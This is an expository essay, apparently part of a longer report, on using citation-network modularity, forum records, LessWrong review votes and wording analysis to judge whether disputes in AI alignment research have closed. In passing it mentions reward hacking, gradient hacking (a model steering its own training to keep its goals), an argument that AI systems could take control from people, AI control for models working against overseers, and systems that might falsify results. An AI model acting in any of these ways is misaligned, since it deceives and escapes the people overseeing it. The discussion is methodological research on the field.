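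A single review article, published in 2020, was responsible for most of the decline. Nakajima and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples of the area's papers and compared the samples that included the review with those that did not. Without the review, about 20% of the decline remained. In each of the other two areas, the paper most strongly associated with the decline mattered less. Without that paper, about 50% of the decline remained in superstring theory and about 80% in graph representation learning.

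The eight-paper example shows how a review can do this in an ordinary citation network too. Suppose a ninth paper surveys the subject and cites all eight papers in the version where one citation crosses between the groups, which brings the total to 21 links. If the survey is placed in either group, *Q* is 16/21 − (25/42)² − (17/42)² ≈ 0.24, down from 0.42, even though nobody on either side has changed their mind or read anything more by the other. Alignment researchers also write long survey articles, so anybody measuring their literature would want to see the curve with and without them.

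In superstring theory, modularity fell in the mid-1980s, after Michael Green and John Schwarz removed a mathematical inconsistency that had held the theory back. Physicists who had worked on gravity, particles and field theory began to draw on the same literature. They have argued ever since about whether the theory describes the real world, so modularity can be low within an area while researchers still dispute whether its central idea is right.

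Modularity in graph representation learning, a branch of machine learning, fell for several years to a minimum in 2019–2021 and then rose through 2024. On Shwed and Bearman's reading, the rise would suggest that a dispute had opened. Nakajima and colleagues interpret it as an area dividing into specialities after it had come together. Their networks differ from Shwed and Bearman's, so the scores are not comparable, but in both cases a change in modularity could reflect either a dispute or the field's development. Modularity falls as a young field develops a common literature, because its early papers cite scattered work.

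A change in editorial practice may be enough to make a citation network look less divided. *Mapping Interdisciplinary Fields* tracks two HIV/AIDS journals from 1988 to 2008, linking papers that have references in common. Modularity, a measure of how strongly a network divides into clusters, rose over the two decades, except for a sharp drop when the journals began putting discipline-like labels on their articles.

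Other cases involve no contested claim. *Does bibliometric research confer legitimacy to research assessment practice* covers papers on the journal impact factor, which measures how often other papers cite a journal's articles. The modularity of their citation network fell from above 0.7 to below 0.4 during the 1990s and 2000s, a sign that research on such measures had consolidated. A handbook and an influential textbook came out at about the same time.

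### Size and software

Modularity also depends on the size of the network. For example, a network might consist of groups of four papers, with every pair in a group linked and one citation joining each group to the next in a ring. With *k* groups there are 7*k* links, and the modularity *Q* is 6/7 − 1/*k*. *Q* is 0.61 for four groups (16 papers) and 0.85 for 100 groups (400 papers). The larger literature seems much more divided, although its groups are linked to their neighbours in the same way.

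Shwed and Bearman, and later adams and Light, corrected for this by dividing modularity by the logarithm of the number of papers. In the ring, dividing by the natural logarithm overcorrects, and the score falls from 0.22 to 0.14, because *Q* can never exceed 1 while the logarithm keeps growing. If the number of papers per period rises from 1,000 to 10,000 and *Q* does not change, the scaled score still falls by a quarter. This could explain some of the decline that adams and Light found, since their literature was growing too, although they describe a sharp drop and the division would lower the score gradually. In a field that grows as quickly as alignment research, it would be sensible to publish both the scaled and the unscaled curves.

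*Q* also depends on the clustering algorithm. The *Clusters* slides apply four algorithms to the same small network, the characters of *A Midsummer Night's Dream* linked by who speaks after whom, and *Q* ranges from 0.369 to 0.472. Two teams could report different values for the same literature. Trends in *Q* are probably more reliable than individual values, and adams and Light got similar results from two algorithms.

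### Hostile citations and missing ones

Shwed and Bearman count every citation as the same kind of link, whatever the citing author thought of the paper. Bruggeman, Traag and Uitermark (2012) objected in *Detecting Communities through Network Data* that some citations are attacks. They extended modularity to count hostile citations as negative links, and found that a small proportion of negative links, no more than is common in science, changed the clusters significantly.

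The objection matters in the eight-paper example. Suppose that six of the seven citations between the groups are rebuttals. Removing them restores the network with a single link between the groups and raises *Q* from 0.13 back to 0.42. If instead every paper rebutted or replied to every paper on the other side, all eight would link to one another. No grouping would then score above zero, so the network would look the same as if the groups agreed.

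Something like this happened in the literature on same-sex parenting. A 2012 article by the sociologist Mark Regnerus challenged the finding of no difference, and several authors and associations that supported that finding cited the article solely to refute it. Each of these citations tied a dissenter more closely to the majority in the network. The effect must have been tiny in a network of thousands of papers, but it might not be tiny in a literature of a few hundred, where a handful of papers attract most of the criticism.

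Bruggeman and colleagues also argued that the clusters in a scientific literature are specialised subfields rather than opposing camps, and that the lack of a citation between two papers does not mean their authors disagree. In alignment, for example, people who study what happens inside a model may rarely cite people who study reward models because they work on something else. Researchers may also fail to cite an argument because they have never come across it.

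In their reply, Shwed and Bearman said that the critics had misunderstood what clusters do in the procedure. The 2010 analysis, they argued, is about how much divisions of any kind matter to the network, so the clusters need not be camps. But then modularity can fall for any reason that brings subfields together, including reasons unrelated to the disputed claim. They also called the proposed improvement self-defeating, because sorting citations into friendly and hostile ones takes the expert judgement they had set out to avoid. That objection is fair, since whoever labels the citations in a live dispute is likely to have a view about it.

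Dissenters do not always form a cluster either. *Clouding climate science* (Light, Theis and colleagues, 2023) compared climate scientists who accept the consensus with those who reject it, and found that those who reject it are scattered individuals rather than a coherent network. Low modularity correctly indicates a consensus in this case because the dissenters are few. Modularity would look much the same if they were numerous but equally scattered, so the modularity curve cannot replace a count of opinions.

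Language models can now do some of the sorting that required experts in 2012. In *The backbone of science* (2026), Jeong, Marinelli and colleagues used one to pick out, from each paper's references, the works without which the paper would not have been possible. They compared the full and pruned citation networks in five fields, including natural language processing. Pruning left roughly 15% to 25% of the links in most fields. In natural language processing, 6,990 papers had 22,711 citations among them, and the model kept about 4,500 or 4,800, depending on the prompt.

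In all five fields, the full networks were more strongly clustered than those pruned to only the important references, as measured by robustness modularity, which is not the same as *Q*. Part of the gap may just reflect the number of links, since randomly pruned networks scored lower still. The most cited papers were nearly the same either way. Two researchers studying the same claim, one with the full network and one with the pruned network, could therefore largely agree on which papers are most influential but disagree about how divided the field is.

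The two prompts were similar, but for papers with more than a few selected references, only about a third of the references selected with either prompt were selected with both. A team that prunes its network would need to use the same prompt and model for every period, or a change of software might be mistaken for a change in the field. Jeong and colleagues selected references by importance, whether or not the author agreed with them. A paper can be the main inspiration for a reply that disputes it, so their pruning would not answer Bruggeman's objection. Answering it would require reading the sentence in which each citation appears, a method that belongs with the measures of wording.

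### Testing an alignment claim

The contested claims in these studies come from medicine, climate science and sociology. The closest case to alignment is graph representation learning, but Nakajima and colleagues studied how that area came together, not whether its members agreed. A test on alignment should start with a narrow claim, such as the one about reward models in the eight-paper example.

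The first difficulty would be finding the relevant papers. The search terms "ultraviolet radiation" and "cancer" pick out one question fairly well, but researchers have discussed the reward model claim under several names, including "reward hacking" and "overoptimisation", and "reward hacking" also appears in work on robots and game-playing programs. Adams and Light's remedy should also work here. An analyst could take the references of a few papers that address the claim directly, follow them outwards one step at a time, and check whether these smaller sets give the same curve as the full search.

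The choice of index matters too. Web of Science, which adams and Light searched, is a poor fit for a field that publishes so much in preprints. OpenAlex, which Nakajima and colleagues used for two of their areas, covers more preprints but would still leave out most forum posts. Including preprints also creates duplicates, because one paper often has separate records for its preprint and its published version. Nakajima and colleagues merged such records by comparing titles and first authors.

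How many papers would be enough? In a literature with two camps whose papers have equal numbers of links, *Q* is the share of citations that stay inside a camp, minus one half. Suppose that share falls from 80% in one period to 75% in the next. For the fall to be twice its standard error, each period needs about

4 × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.05² ≈ 556 links.

In the natural language processing network of Jeong and colleagues, a paper cited on average 3.2 others in the set, so 556 links would take about 170 papers. The true requirement is higher because an author who belongs to a camp tends to cite that camp throughout a paper, so the citations in one paper are not independent. If this triples the requirement, each period needs about 500 papers, and two non-overlapping periods need 1,000.

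That is a rough guess, and the resampling that Nakajima and colleagues used could replace it with a measurement. They drew 1,000 random samples of the papers in each period, with repeats allowed, and recalculated modularity for each sample. If the range of scores for one period lies mostly below the range for the period before, the fall is unlikely to depend on a few papers in the set. The smallest set that Adams and Light used had only 523 papers for more than three decades and still showed the spiral pattern. A fall as steep as theirs takes fewer papers to detect than a fall of five points.

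Even with enough papers, falling modularity could mean either that alignment researchers were coming to agree or that they were only now forming a common literature. To help tell which, the same team could also measure modularity for an undisputed machine learning topic of about the same age and growth rate, such as a widely used training technique. If modularity fell equally fast for both, the fall would not be evidence that researchers had settled the reward model claim. If it fell much faster for the claim, agreement would become a better explanation, though a prominent review could still account for the difference.

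The team should also check that there was a dispute. High modularity in the earliest period is weak evidence of one, because adams and Light found that a very small literature gives erratic scores, with nearly everyone working alone on a new problem. The team could read the most cited papers from the first period, as adams and Light did, to see whether any argued against each other.

The method is least suited to distinguishing agreement that a problem exists from agreement about how severe it is. Researchers who agree that reward models have flaws, but not about how much harm will follow, will cite the same experiments, so their papers will probably fall in the same cluster. Modularity could then drop and stay low while they still disagreed completely about severity. A separate search could collect only the papers that argue about consequences in future systems, but there may not be 500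 of those in any period.

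## What do citation counts miss when arguments are made in forum posts?

Much of the argument about alignment takes place in posts on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and personal blogs, and citation indexes leave most of these out. If one side of a dispute writes papers and the other writes posts, a citation network will include most of the first side's work and little of the second's.

### How alignment came to be argued on forums

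Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been writing about the dangers of advanced AI for years, started LessWrong in 2009 as a site about human reasoning. By 2015, according to the EA Forum's history of the site, activity had fallen to a fraction of its peak. A full-time team relaunched it in late 2017. Researchers working on the mathematical theory of alignment had had their own small site, the Agent Foundations Forum, since about 2015, and the Alignment Forum replaced it in October 2018. The Alignment Forum's founders, whom the EA Forum quotes, wanted a place where leading researchers could discuss new ideas and newcomers could join the field. Only approved members can post there, but their posts also appear on LessWrong, where any user can comment.

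Several influential arguments first appeared on these sites. At the end of 2017, Scott Garrabrant of MIRI described four ways a measure can stop tracking what people care about once they optimise for it. In October 2019, Evan Hubinger wrote about "gradient hacking", the possibility that a model could behave during training in ways that stop training from changing its goals. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) still credits that post with coining the term. In 2022, Ajeya Cotra argued that if companies trained very capable models with today's methods and no special precautions, the models would probably end up taking control from people.

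### Putting posts and papers in one collection

In *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) collected 2,138 Alignment Forum posts and 707 alignment papers from the preprint server arXiv, along with blogs, books, newsletters and transcripts. Forum posts made up 75% of the posts and preprints combined. This overstates the forum's share of the work, because posts are often much shorter than papers, but an analyst who used only the preprints would have had a quarter of the documents in those two groups.

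They then used a language model to turn each title and abstract into a list of numbers, and grouped documents with similar numbers into five clusters. Theoretical work, including work on governance and human values, appeared mostly on the Alignment Forum, and applied work mostly on arXiv. This division probably affects existence and severity claims differently, because an experiment showing that a problem occurs fits easily into a paper, while an argument about what future systems will do is often an essay. An index that covers only papers could therefore include most of the evidence on an existence claim but little of the argument over the matching severity claim.

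A few people wrote much of the theoretical literature. In the cluster on the foundations of alignment, the five most prolific authors wrote at most 444 of the 988 documents (45%), and fewer if they wrote some together. If two or three of them turned to other subjects, the number of new posts would fall sharply, and we could not tell from the count alone whether a dispute had been resolved.

The collection also shows how a gap in the data can look like a change in the field. In the first version, the number of arXiv papers dropped dramatically after 2019 while the number of forum posts kept increasing. Kirchner and colleagues suspected that they had missed recent papers, so they trained a program to recognise alignment research among all the papers in arXiv's AI section. Once they added the papers it found, the number of arXiv papers was increasing as fast as the number of forum posts. Someone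 using the first version to judge when a dispute ended could have mistaken the missing papers for a sign that it had closed.

Later collections mostly leave out forum posts. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a systematic review, covers only peer-reviewed work, although it calls LessWrong and the Alignment Forum central platforms for certain communities. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) omits research that companies made public in forms other than papers. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, a 2026 LessWrong post, describes a database of nearly 4,000 papers. Its author started with about 350 papers, collected some 8,000 that cited at least three of them, and had Anthropic's model Claude keep those that were clearly about AI safety. The author warns that the database under-represents blog posts and anything else without an arXiv record, and has started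 working on a way to include forum posts.

Nobody seems to have counted forum links across the reference lists of alignment papers. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* cites at least five, including one to a researcher's "shortform", a running page of brief notes. LessWrong counts links between its own posts, which it calls pingbacks. In a December 2023 tally, Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin" had 159, all but two from other authors. Alex Turner's "Reward is not the optimization target", which disputes a common assumption about what reward does to a model in training, had 63, but 17 came from Turner's own posts. Anyone using pingbacks as a substitute for citations would need to remove such self-links, as analysts often do with self-citations in papers.

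### Posts that no index holds

Google Scholar includes some forum posts. At the time of *Google Scholar is now listing some EA Forum posts*, a search returned about 48 from the entire EA Forum, some with the wrong titles. Websites can help Scholar index their pages by adding hidden tags that give each page's title, author and date. The writer Gwern got his site into Scholar this way, as he explains in the comments on *Citability of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum*. In *Sayhan Yalvacer's Shortform*, Yalvacer argues that the forums also need a tool that produces ready-made references, and thinks the lack of one is partly why policy reports largely ignore forum research.

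Here is a small example of what missing posts can do. Suppose ten documents discuss the reward model claim from the eight-paper example. Five accept the claim, and all five are papers. The other five doubt it, and only one of these is a paper, while four are forum posts. Within each camp every document cites all the earlier ones, which makes ten links per camp. Four citations cross between the camps, two of them involving the doubting paper. With all ten documents, the modularity is

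*Q* = 2 × (10/24 − (24/48)²) ≈ 0.33.

An index without the forum posts has only six papers.

| | All ten documents | Papers only |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the claim | 5 | 5 |
| Doubt the claim | 5 | 1 |
| Links within a camp | 20 | 10 |
| Links between camps | 4 | 2 |
| Highest *Q* for a split into camps | 0.33 | below 0 |

In the papers-only network, no grouping has modularity above zero. The doubting paper's four allies are missing, and its only remaining links are to papers on the other side, so it looks like part of a single community. If the doubters had published papers in an earlier period and then moved to the forums, modularity in the indexed network would fall from 0.33 to zero. Shwed and Bearman would take that as a sign of consensus if it lasted, even though nobody had changed their mind.

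Missing posts can also make a dispute look more open than it is. In the eight-paper example, a survey that cited every paper on both sides lowered *Q* from 0.42 to 0.24. If the survey had been a forum post, *Q* would have stayed at 0.42 in an index that left it out. Similarly, if a critic concedes the point in a post, the index includes the critic's old paper but not the concession. In alignment, missing posts probably make disputes over severity claims look more closed than they are more often than they make them look more open, since so much of the theoretical argument is on the forums.

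### Addresses, comments, edits and credit

Even when a reference list includes a forum post, a citation index may not recognise it. The same work can have several titles and addresses. One copy of a paper by Kirchner's team is titled *Understanding AI alignment research*, and another is titled *Researching Alignment Research* (2022). The team's summary, *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*, has separate addresses on the Alignment Forum, LessWrong and a mirror site. Authors are also unsure how to describe posts. In *How to cite LessWrong as an academic source*, one user says they cited a post as a blog. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) lists "Alignment Forum" as the author of a post by Richard Ngo.

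If six papers cite the same post, two at each of its three addresses, an analyst who links papers that share a reference will find only three linked pairs instead of 15 (6 × 5 / 2). The papers have more in common than the network shows, so a dispute among their authors looks more open than it is. If several papers name the Alignment Forum as an author, a network of authors will merge everyone who posts there into one person, including people who disagree with each other, so a dispute can look more closed than it is. A short program can fix both errors fairly easily by matching the different addresses of a post and looking up its author.

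Comments are harder to recover. A developer who works on the Alignment Research Dataset, a successor to Kirchner's collection, said in a reply to *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* that the dataset did not yet include them. Forum readers usually make their objections in comments. In a thread under *Review AI alignment posts to help figure out how to make a proper AI Alignment review* (2023), Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, pointed to several technical reviews he had written as comments over about six months. A collection without comments would omit his objections and make the disputes look more closed. Even a collection with comments would be incomplete, because Shah gives most of his feedback on papers to the authors privately. He estimated that making it public would take perhaps ten times as much work.

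Posts can also change after publication. arXiv keeps every version of a paper, whereas a link to a post normally opens the latest text. Alex Turner, for example, rewrote his post "Seeking Power is Often Robustly Instrumental in MDPs" for LessWrong's review of 2019 posts. If an author withdraws a claim in an edit, papers that criticised it will still seem to address the author's current view, and the dispute will look more open than it is. To someone who reads only the current text, the critics will instead seem to have misread the post. An analyst can avoid both problems by using an archived copy from the date of each citation.

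Credit for an argument often goes to a later paper. Garrabrant's four-way classification became a paper with David Manheim, which researchers can now cite instead of the post. Neel Nanda's study of how a small network learns arithmetic also began as a forum post. arXiv rejected it twice, once after he had reformatted it as a standard paper, and a conference paper followed in 2023. Indexes date an argument to its first paper, so a dispute appears to start later than it did. The paper may also answer objections that readers raised under the post. To an analyst, the claim would then seem unopposed and the dispute more closed than it had been. If people have already stopped debating an argument, a belated paper makes the debate look active again.

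Few posts become papers, partly because converting them takes a lot of work. Issa Rice logged 89 hours converting one Alignment Forum post into a paper.

### What votes record

Forums also produce records that journals do not. On LessWrong, users can vote a comment up or down for its quality and separately mark whether they agree with it. Posts have only the first kind of vote. A high score on a post therefore shows that readers thought it worth reading, perhaps as a good statement of a view they reject.

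Agreement scores on comments are an imperfect measure of opinion because users' votes do not count equally. Users gain karma, a running total of the votes others give them, and people with more karma have stronger votes. The EA Forum copied this system from LessWrong. *Revisiting the karma system* reports that its writer had three to six times a beginner's strong-vote power there after fewer than a dozen posts. Suppose nine beginners agree with a comment, with one point each, and two established users disagree, with five points each. The score is −1, although nine of the eleven voters agreed.

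Users dispute whether this weighting is a good idea. In *Poll*, a 2025 thread on the EA Forum, Toby Tremlett defended it, arguing that karma corresponds fairly well to good judgement about content and that he usually agreed when users voted a post below zero. *Revisiting the karma system* raises the worry that a few powerful voters decide what everyone else reads, which encourages groupthink. This worry matters more for measuring closure, because people who write views that the community likes gain more power over the scores, so the scores could show growing agreement when opinion has not changed.

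### The annual review

Most votes on a post arrive within days. LessWrong has also run a review every winter since 2019, in which users judge posts from the year before. LessWrong compares it to peer review and says that posts should face a second look once the initial excitement has faded. The review of 2024 posts began in December 2025, when the posts were between one and two years old, and ended in February 2026.

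Users first nominate posts by voting for them, then write reviews for a month, and finally vote again. *Are we full of bullshit?*, the announcement of the latest round, explains the rules. Each voter has 500 points, and a vote of strength *n* uses *n*(*n* + 1)/2 of them, so votes of strength 1, 4 and 9 use 1, 10 and 45 points. This should encourage voters to save strong votes for the posts they care about most.

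According to *Voting results for the 2024 Review*, users wrote 4,826 posts in 2024 and nominated 671 of them (14%). Of these, 196 received at least one review and a positive vote total. Ninety-four people wrote reviews, and 363 voted. *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* reports similar figures for the previous round, with 100 reviewers and 209 posts reaching the same stage. The site weights each person's votes by their karma-based voting power.

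The 363 voters chose to take part, and LessWrong does not record how many of them do alignment research. Readers come to the site for many subjects, and in the review of 2020 posts, a calculator for the risk of catching COVID ranked first among all voters but not among those with at least 1,000 karma. LessWrong publishes results for both groups, which helps, but high karma shows only that someone has been popular on the site. One commenter on the latest announcement pointed out that very active users can spend all 500 points more easily than occasional readers.

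Voters are asked whether a post made an important intellectual contribution, which differs from asking whether it is right. A post that started a productive argument could deserve a high score even if it was wrong. Another commenter objected that the review does not try to find errors, since a post needs positive votes to get in, and proposed a second contest for popular posts that turned out to be wrong. A reply said that anyone could make such a list by comparing the original scores with the review results. That comparison might be useful, but a post can also score lower in the review because its subject went out of fashion, and most posts never get a review score.

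The review is better at preserving objections. When the site features a winning post, it also shows any critical review of that post that gained at least ten karma. For example, the winning post on AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are working against their overseers, appears with John Wentworth's case against it. A citation index would register the post's success but not Wentworth's objection. But a critical review can also help the post it attacks, because a nominated post needs only one review, favourable or not, to reach the final vote. One user suggested that critical reviews should not count for this purpose.

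Each post goes through the review only once, so the results cannot show whether opinion on a particular claim is converging. In January 2021 a user came closer to measuring this by posting polls that asked readers how likely each of 26 claims from the 2019 review was to be true. Repeating those polls with the same wording would allow a comparison over time, though only among LessWrong users who chose to answer.

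### Speed against scrutiny

Researchers who publish informally can share a result on the day they finish it. In the 2023 thread on alignment reviews, one commenter said that peer-reviewed venues consider a four-month turnaround good and have few reviewers who know alignment well. Readers of a forum post can object in public within hours. A forum reader found the mistake in the Forecasting Research Institute's account of its rapid-progress scenario. Public argument also helps people who do not take part in it. Another commenter thought that a long series of published dialogues between MIRI and its critics had changed the minds of many readers, though not really those of the people arguing.

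The main objection is that few posts get this kind of attention. *An Alignment Journal* (2026), a plan for a new peer-reviewed journal, describes feedback on informal research as extremely uneven, with little deep expert review except for the most popular work. Shah similarly complained in the 2023 thread that forum comments tended to repeat old disagreements about whether a line of work was worth doing and did not engage with its details, partly because typical commenters did not know enough machine learning. He added that people often accepted the technical claims but disagreed about the work's value. If so, a forum can show constant argument about work whose technical claims hardly anyone disputes.

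*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) reports a pilot study that coded alignment papers for several signs of good practice and found independent verification in none of them. The full study is meant to cover at least 30 papers, so the pilot is probably small. Still, its result gives little reason to treat a claim in a paper as better tested than the same claim in a forum post.

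Adam Shimi, Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret reviewed Alignment Forum posts in *Reviews for the Alignment Forum* to see what peer review for alignment might look like. *An Alignment Journal* describes a plan to pay reviewers and credit them by name. If the journal attracts work that would otherwise have stayed on the forums, citation indexes will begin to include authors they previously missed. In the ten-document example, publishing the four posts as papers would raise *Q* from zero to 0.33, which an analyst who did not know about the journal could mistake for the start of a dispute.

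## What do changes in wording and terminology show?

A citation network leaves out the sentence in which each citation appears. That sentence may present a claim as a guess, a finding or a mistake, and authors tend to phrase a claim differently once their community accepts it. Analysts can look for these changes by reading, by searching for telltale words, or by having a language model score the texts. The results are harder to interpret in alignment than in most fields, because the field's central word has changed meaning and some of its problems have more than one name.

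### How a claim loses its qualifiers

From 1975 to 1977 Bruno Latour observed Roger Guillemin's hormone research laboratory at the Salk Institute in California. In *Laboratory Life* (1979), Latour and the sociologist Steve Woolgar sorted statements in scientific papers into five types by how much they read like facts, from speculation to things that everybody takes for granted. In their account, a laboratory's main purpose is to move statements toward being taken for granted, though statements can also move back.

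Their main case was a hormone called TRF. Guillemin and a competitor, Andrew Schally, established its definitive structure in 1969. *Is scientific knowledge socially constructed?* explains that this was before Latour came to the laboratory, so he pieced the story together from publications, interviews, lab notes and citation data. While the structure was in doubt, scientists had several possibilities to rule out. Once it was settled, they could state it without saying who had found it or how.

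The reward model claim could pass through similar stages in these invented sentences:

- "Long training against a reward model may make a chat model's answers worse."
- "Smith argues that long training against a reward model makes answers worse."
- "Long training against a reward model makes answers worse."
- "We stopped training early."

By the last sentence, the writer assumes the claim without stating it, expecting readers to know why anyone would stop early. A search for the claim's wording would find nothing, so acceptance is hardest to detect when it is most complete.

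Claims can lose their qualifiers without anyone testing them. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* traces the citations behind two popular figures, one about food and one about water. About 80% of the citation chains for the food figure and 60% of those for the water figure ended in a document that either gave no data or source for the claim or did not contain it. At least six documents cited a 2014 United Nations report for the food figure, but the figure does not appear in that report.

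Authors may also use qualifiers to be polite. James Watson and Francis Crick began their paper on the structure of DNA with "We wish to suggest". *Some linguistic and pragmatic considerations affecting science reporting in English* uses this to show that scientists are expected to sound modest even when they are sure. Authors also write more plainly in their methods and results sections than in the introduction and discussion, so an analyst has to compare the same part of each paper. According to *Towards medical knowmetrics*, a 2004 study found cautious wording in about 11% of sentences in biomedical abstracts. These sentences are hard to identify with software because the same word can be cautious in one sentence and not in another. In an example from *Recognizing speculative language in biomedical research articles*, "indicates" introduces a fact when an empty cell in a table "indicates"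 that the researchers did not use a search term, but speculation when the absence of a protein "indicates" what another protein does.

Some qualifiers are part of the claim. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) states without qualification that many systems learn to exploit flaws in their rewards, but says that future systems rewarded for new scientific findings "might" falsify their results. The first is an existence claim and the second is part of a severity claim. A forecast would probably keep its "might" even if every researcher took the danger seriously, so the loss of qualifiers is a better sign of closure in disputes over existence than in disputes over severity.

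### Acceptance without citation

Authors eventually stop citing the source of an idea that everyone knows. The sociologist Robert Merton called this "obliteration by incorporation" in 1968. Physicists who write about general relativity, for example, rarely cite Einstein's 1915 paper.

Meng, Varol and Barabási (2023), in *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science*, measured the effect in physics. Their software searched the full text of papers for catchphrases, such as "quantum discord", that point experts to one particular discovery, and matched each phrase to the paper or papers behind it. If an author used the phrase but cited none of those papers, they counted a hidden citation. They found 343 topics with hidden citations, and the original papers had on average about as many hidden citations as ordinary ones. For the 1981 paper that introduced cosmological inflation, the hidden citations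 were 8.8 times as numerous. (Meng and colleagues call these figures for single papers provisional, because their method works on topics.)

The probability that an author who mentioned a discovery would also cite its source fell by about 20% over 20 years. It was lower for topics that authors mentioned more often (a correlation of −0.61) and almost unrelated to the topic's citation count. Mentions that don't cite the source are called hidden citations, and some of them credit other works instead. In three of the four topics that Meng and colleagues examined closely, around 60% of hidden citations came with a citation to another paper that did cite the original.

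A falling citation count can therefore mean that researchers have accepted an idea or forgotten it. Counting mentions of the idea as well helps to distinguish the two, as in this invented example.

| | Earlier | Later, if absorbed | Later, if neglected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers that mention the idea | 100 | 200 | 50 |
| Papers that cite its source | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Share of mentions with a citation | 60% | 15% | 60% |

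Citations halve in both cases, but only the first looks like obliteration by incorporation. Even there, the table shows only that the idea is familiar, not that researchers accept it. For example, physicists could all mention superstring theory without citing a source and still dispute it.

### Searching for words of disagreement

Lamers and colleagues searched nearly five million articles in Elsevier journals for sentences that cite other work and contain a sign of disagreement. They chose 13 terms, including "controversy", "debate", "contradict" and "no consensus", and excluded misleading phrases such as "parliamentary debate". They ran 65 searches, five for each term. One looked for the term alone, and the other four required it to appear within four words of a word about studies, ideas, methods or results, respectively.

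Two of the seven authors then read 50 random results from almost every search and judged, from the sentence alone, whether each one reported a real scientific disagreement. They gave the same answer 85.5% of the time. The preprint by Lamers and colleagues also reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.66. This measure corrects for chance agreement, so 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. Both readers accepted about 95% of the sentences with "no consensus", but only 20% of those found by searching for "contrast" alone. Lamers and colleagues kept the 23 searches in which both readers had accepted at least 80% of the sentences.

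These searches found 455,625 sentences, 0.31% of all those that cite something. The rate differed tenfold between fields.

| Field | Citing sentences that signal disagreement | Roughly one in |
|---|---|---|
| Social sciences and humanities | 0.61% | 160 |
| Biomedical and health sciences | 0.41% | 240 |
| Life and earth sciences | 0.29% | 340 |
| Physical sciences and engineering | 0.15% | 670 |
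| Mathematics and computer science | 0.06% | 1,700 |

Lowering the cut-off to 70% added 13 searches but did not change the order of the fields. Authors were also 2.4 times as likely to signal disagreement when citing other people's work as when citing their own, as expected if the measure works.

The percentages undercount disagreement. Lamers and colleagues preferred to miss cases rather than include false ones, and an earlier machine-learning study classed about 2% of the references in an immunology journal as negative. The differences between fields are more informative, but they may partly reflect writing habits. Computer scientists who think a rival method is worse may publish a table in which it scores lower, without using any of the 13 terms. Comparing a field with its own past partly avoids this problem. In mathematics and computer science, the rate fell by 24% between 2000 and 2015.

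The first problem with using the method on alignment research would be a shortage of sentences that signal disagreement. The articles had about 30 citing sentences each, so 500 alignment papers would have about 15,000. At the computer science rate, only nine of those would signal disagreement. If the true rate then halved, the next 500 papers would have four or five. The standard error of that difference is about 3.7 sentences, so the drop could easily be due to chance. Detecting a halving at two standard errors would take about 1,300 papers in each period.

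The word list would need work too. Lamers and colleagues found that "conflict" matched studies of ethnic conflict, and that the name of a cited author, Debat, also produced a false match. In alignment, "debate" is also the name of a training method in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a judge, so the search would wrongly count papers on that method as disagreement. As the preprint acknowledges, the searches miss disagreement on social media, at conferences and in sentences that cite nothing, so they would leave out most arguments on forums.

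Searching for words of agreement has similar problems. Kedrick and colleagues applied a dictionary of 42 consensus words to the 3,226 physics abstracts in their data that commented on earlier work. One of their examples is a simulation "in excellent agreement" with an experiment. Here "agreement" means that the numbers match, which is little evidence that physicists agree with each other.

### Scoring papers with language models

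Language models could in principle recognise a position that an author expresses in unexpected words. Cheng, He and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?* on high-temperature superconductors, which carry current without resistance at temperatures higher than the standard theory can explain. Physicists have argued about the cause since the late 1980s.

Cheng and colleagues started with 179,538 papers on superconductivity from 1950 to 2025 and kept the most cited tenth from each year, about 18,000 papers. Software grouped the abstracts by topic, and experts refined the groups into nine candidate mechanisms. A language model then scored each paper from 0 (not relevant) to 5 (fully supportive) for each mechanism, guided by 25 abstracts that experts had scored. Of the papers, 5,446 scored above zero on at least one mechanism, and these supported 1.8 mechanisms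 on average.

The scores fit the history physicists tell. Early papers mostly supported the standard explanation, in which vibrations of the crystal bind electrons into pairs. After the discovery of copper-based superconductors in the late 1980s, support split among several rival theories, many of which are still in contention. One of them, the spin-liquid theory, then declined, as experts had already observed. The model also linked the theory of magnetic fluctuations to neutron scattering, the experiment physicists use to study those fluctuations.

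Cheng and colleagues tested the method on 50 random papers, including some that discussed no mechanism and so should score zero. They reworded the instructions and the abstracts, varied the randomness of the output and tried five models. The ranking of the mechanisms hardly changed, and the largest differences came from switching models.

These tests are good evidence that the method is stable, but a model can make the same mistake every time. If it always mistook an abstract's description of a theory for support of that theory, all four tests would miss the error. The main text reports no error rate against independent expert scores. The match with known history is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the model had probably learned that history from its training data. Scoring papers published after its training ended would be a fairer test.

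The data also have limits. Abstracts have little room for reservations, and Lamers and colleagues found that authors mostly signal disagreement near the beginning and end of a paper's full text. Choosing the most cited papers leaves out dissenters who are rarely cited. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not fully separate findings from authors' interpretations, and does not show whether one paper cites another to support or attack it.

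Cheng and colleagues then multiplied each score by the paper's citations and by a factor that favours newer techniques, counting a technique from 2016 about 4.5 times as much as one from 1986. For superconductors made of a single element, this weighting moved support away from the standard explanation, which physicists have long accepted for most of them. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the shift may reveal emerging reinterpretations. It could equally be a product of the weights, in which case the method made a settled question look open.

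A team that scored alignment papers this way would benefit from checking by hand, as Lamers and colleagues did, and from scoring existence and severity claims separately. It would also have to decide what the papers mean by their main terms.

### What "alignment" has meant

*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) traces the phrase "AI alignment" to about 2016, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano and others used it for the problem of giving highly capable future systems the right goals. Other academics and industry researchers picked it up from 2018. In 2022 OpenAI published its paper on InstructGPT, a language model trained on human feedback to follow instructions. The paper applied the term to the behaviour of existing models, describing those that gave untruthful, toxic or unhelpful answers as "not aligned with their users".

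Jha and colleagues distinguish three senses now in use:

- An AI system is aligned if it reliably does the tasks that people give it.
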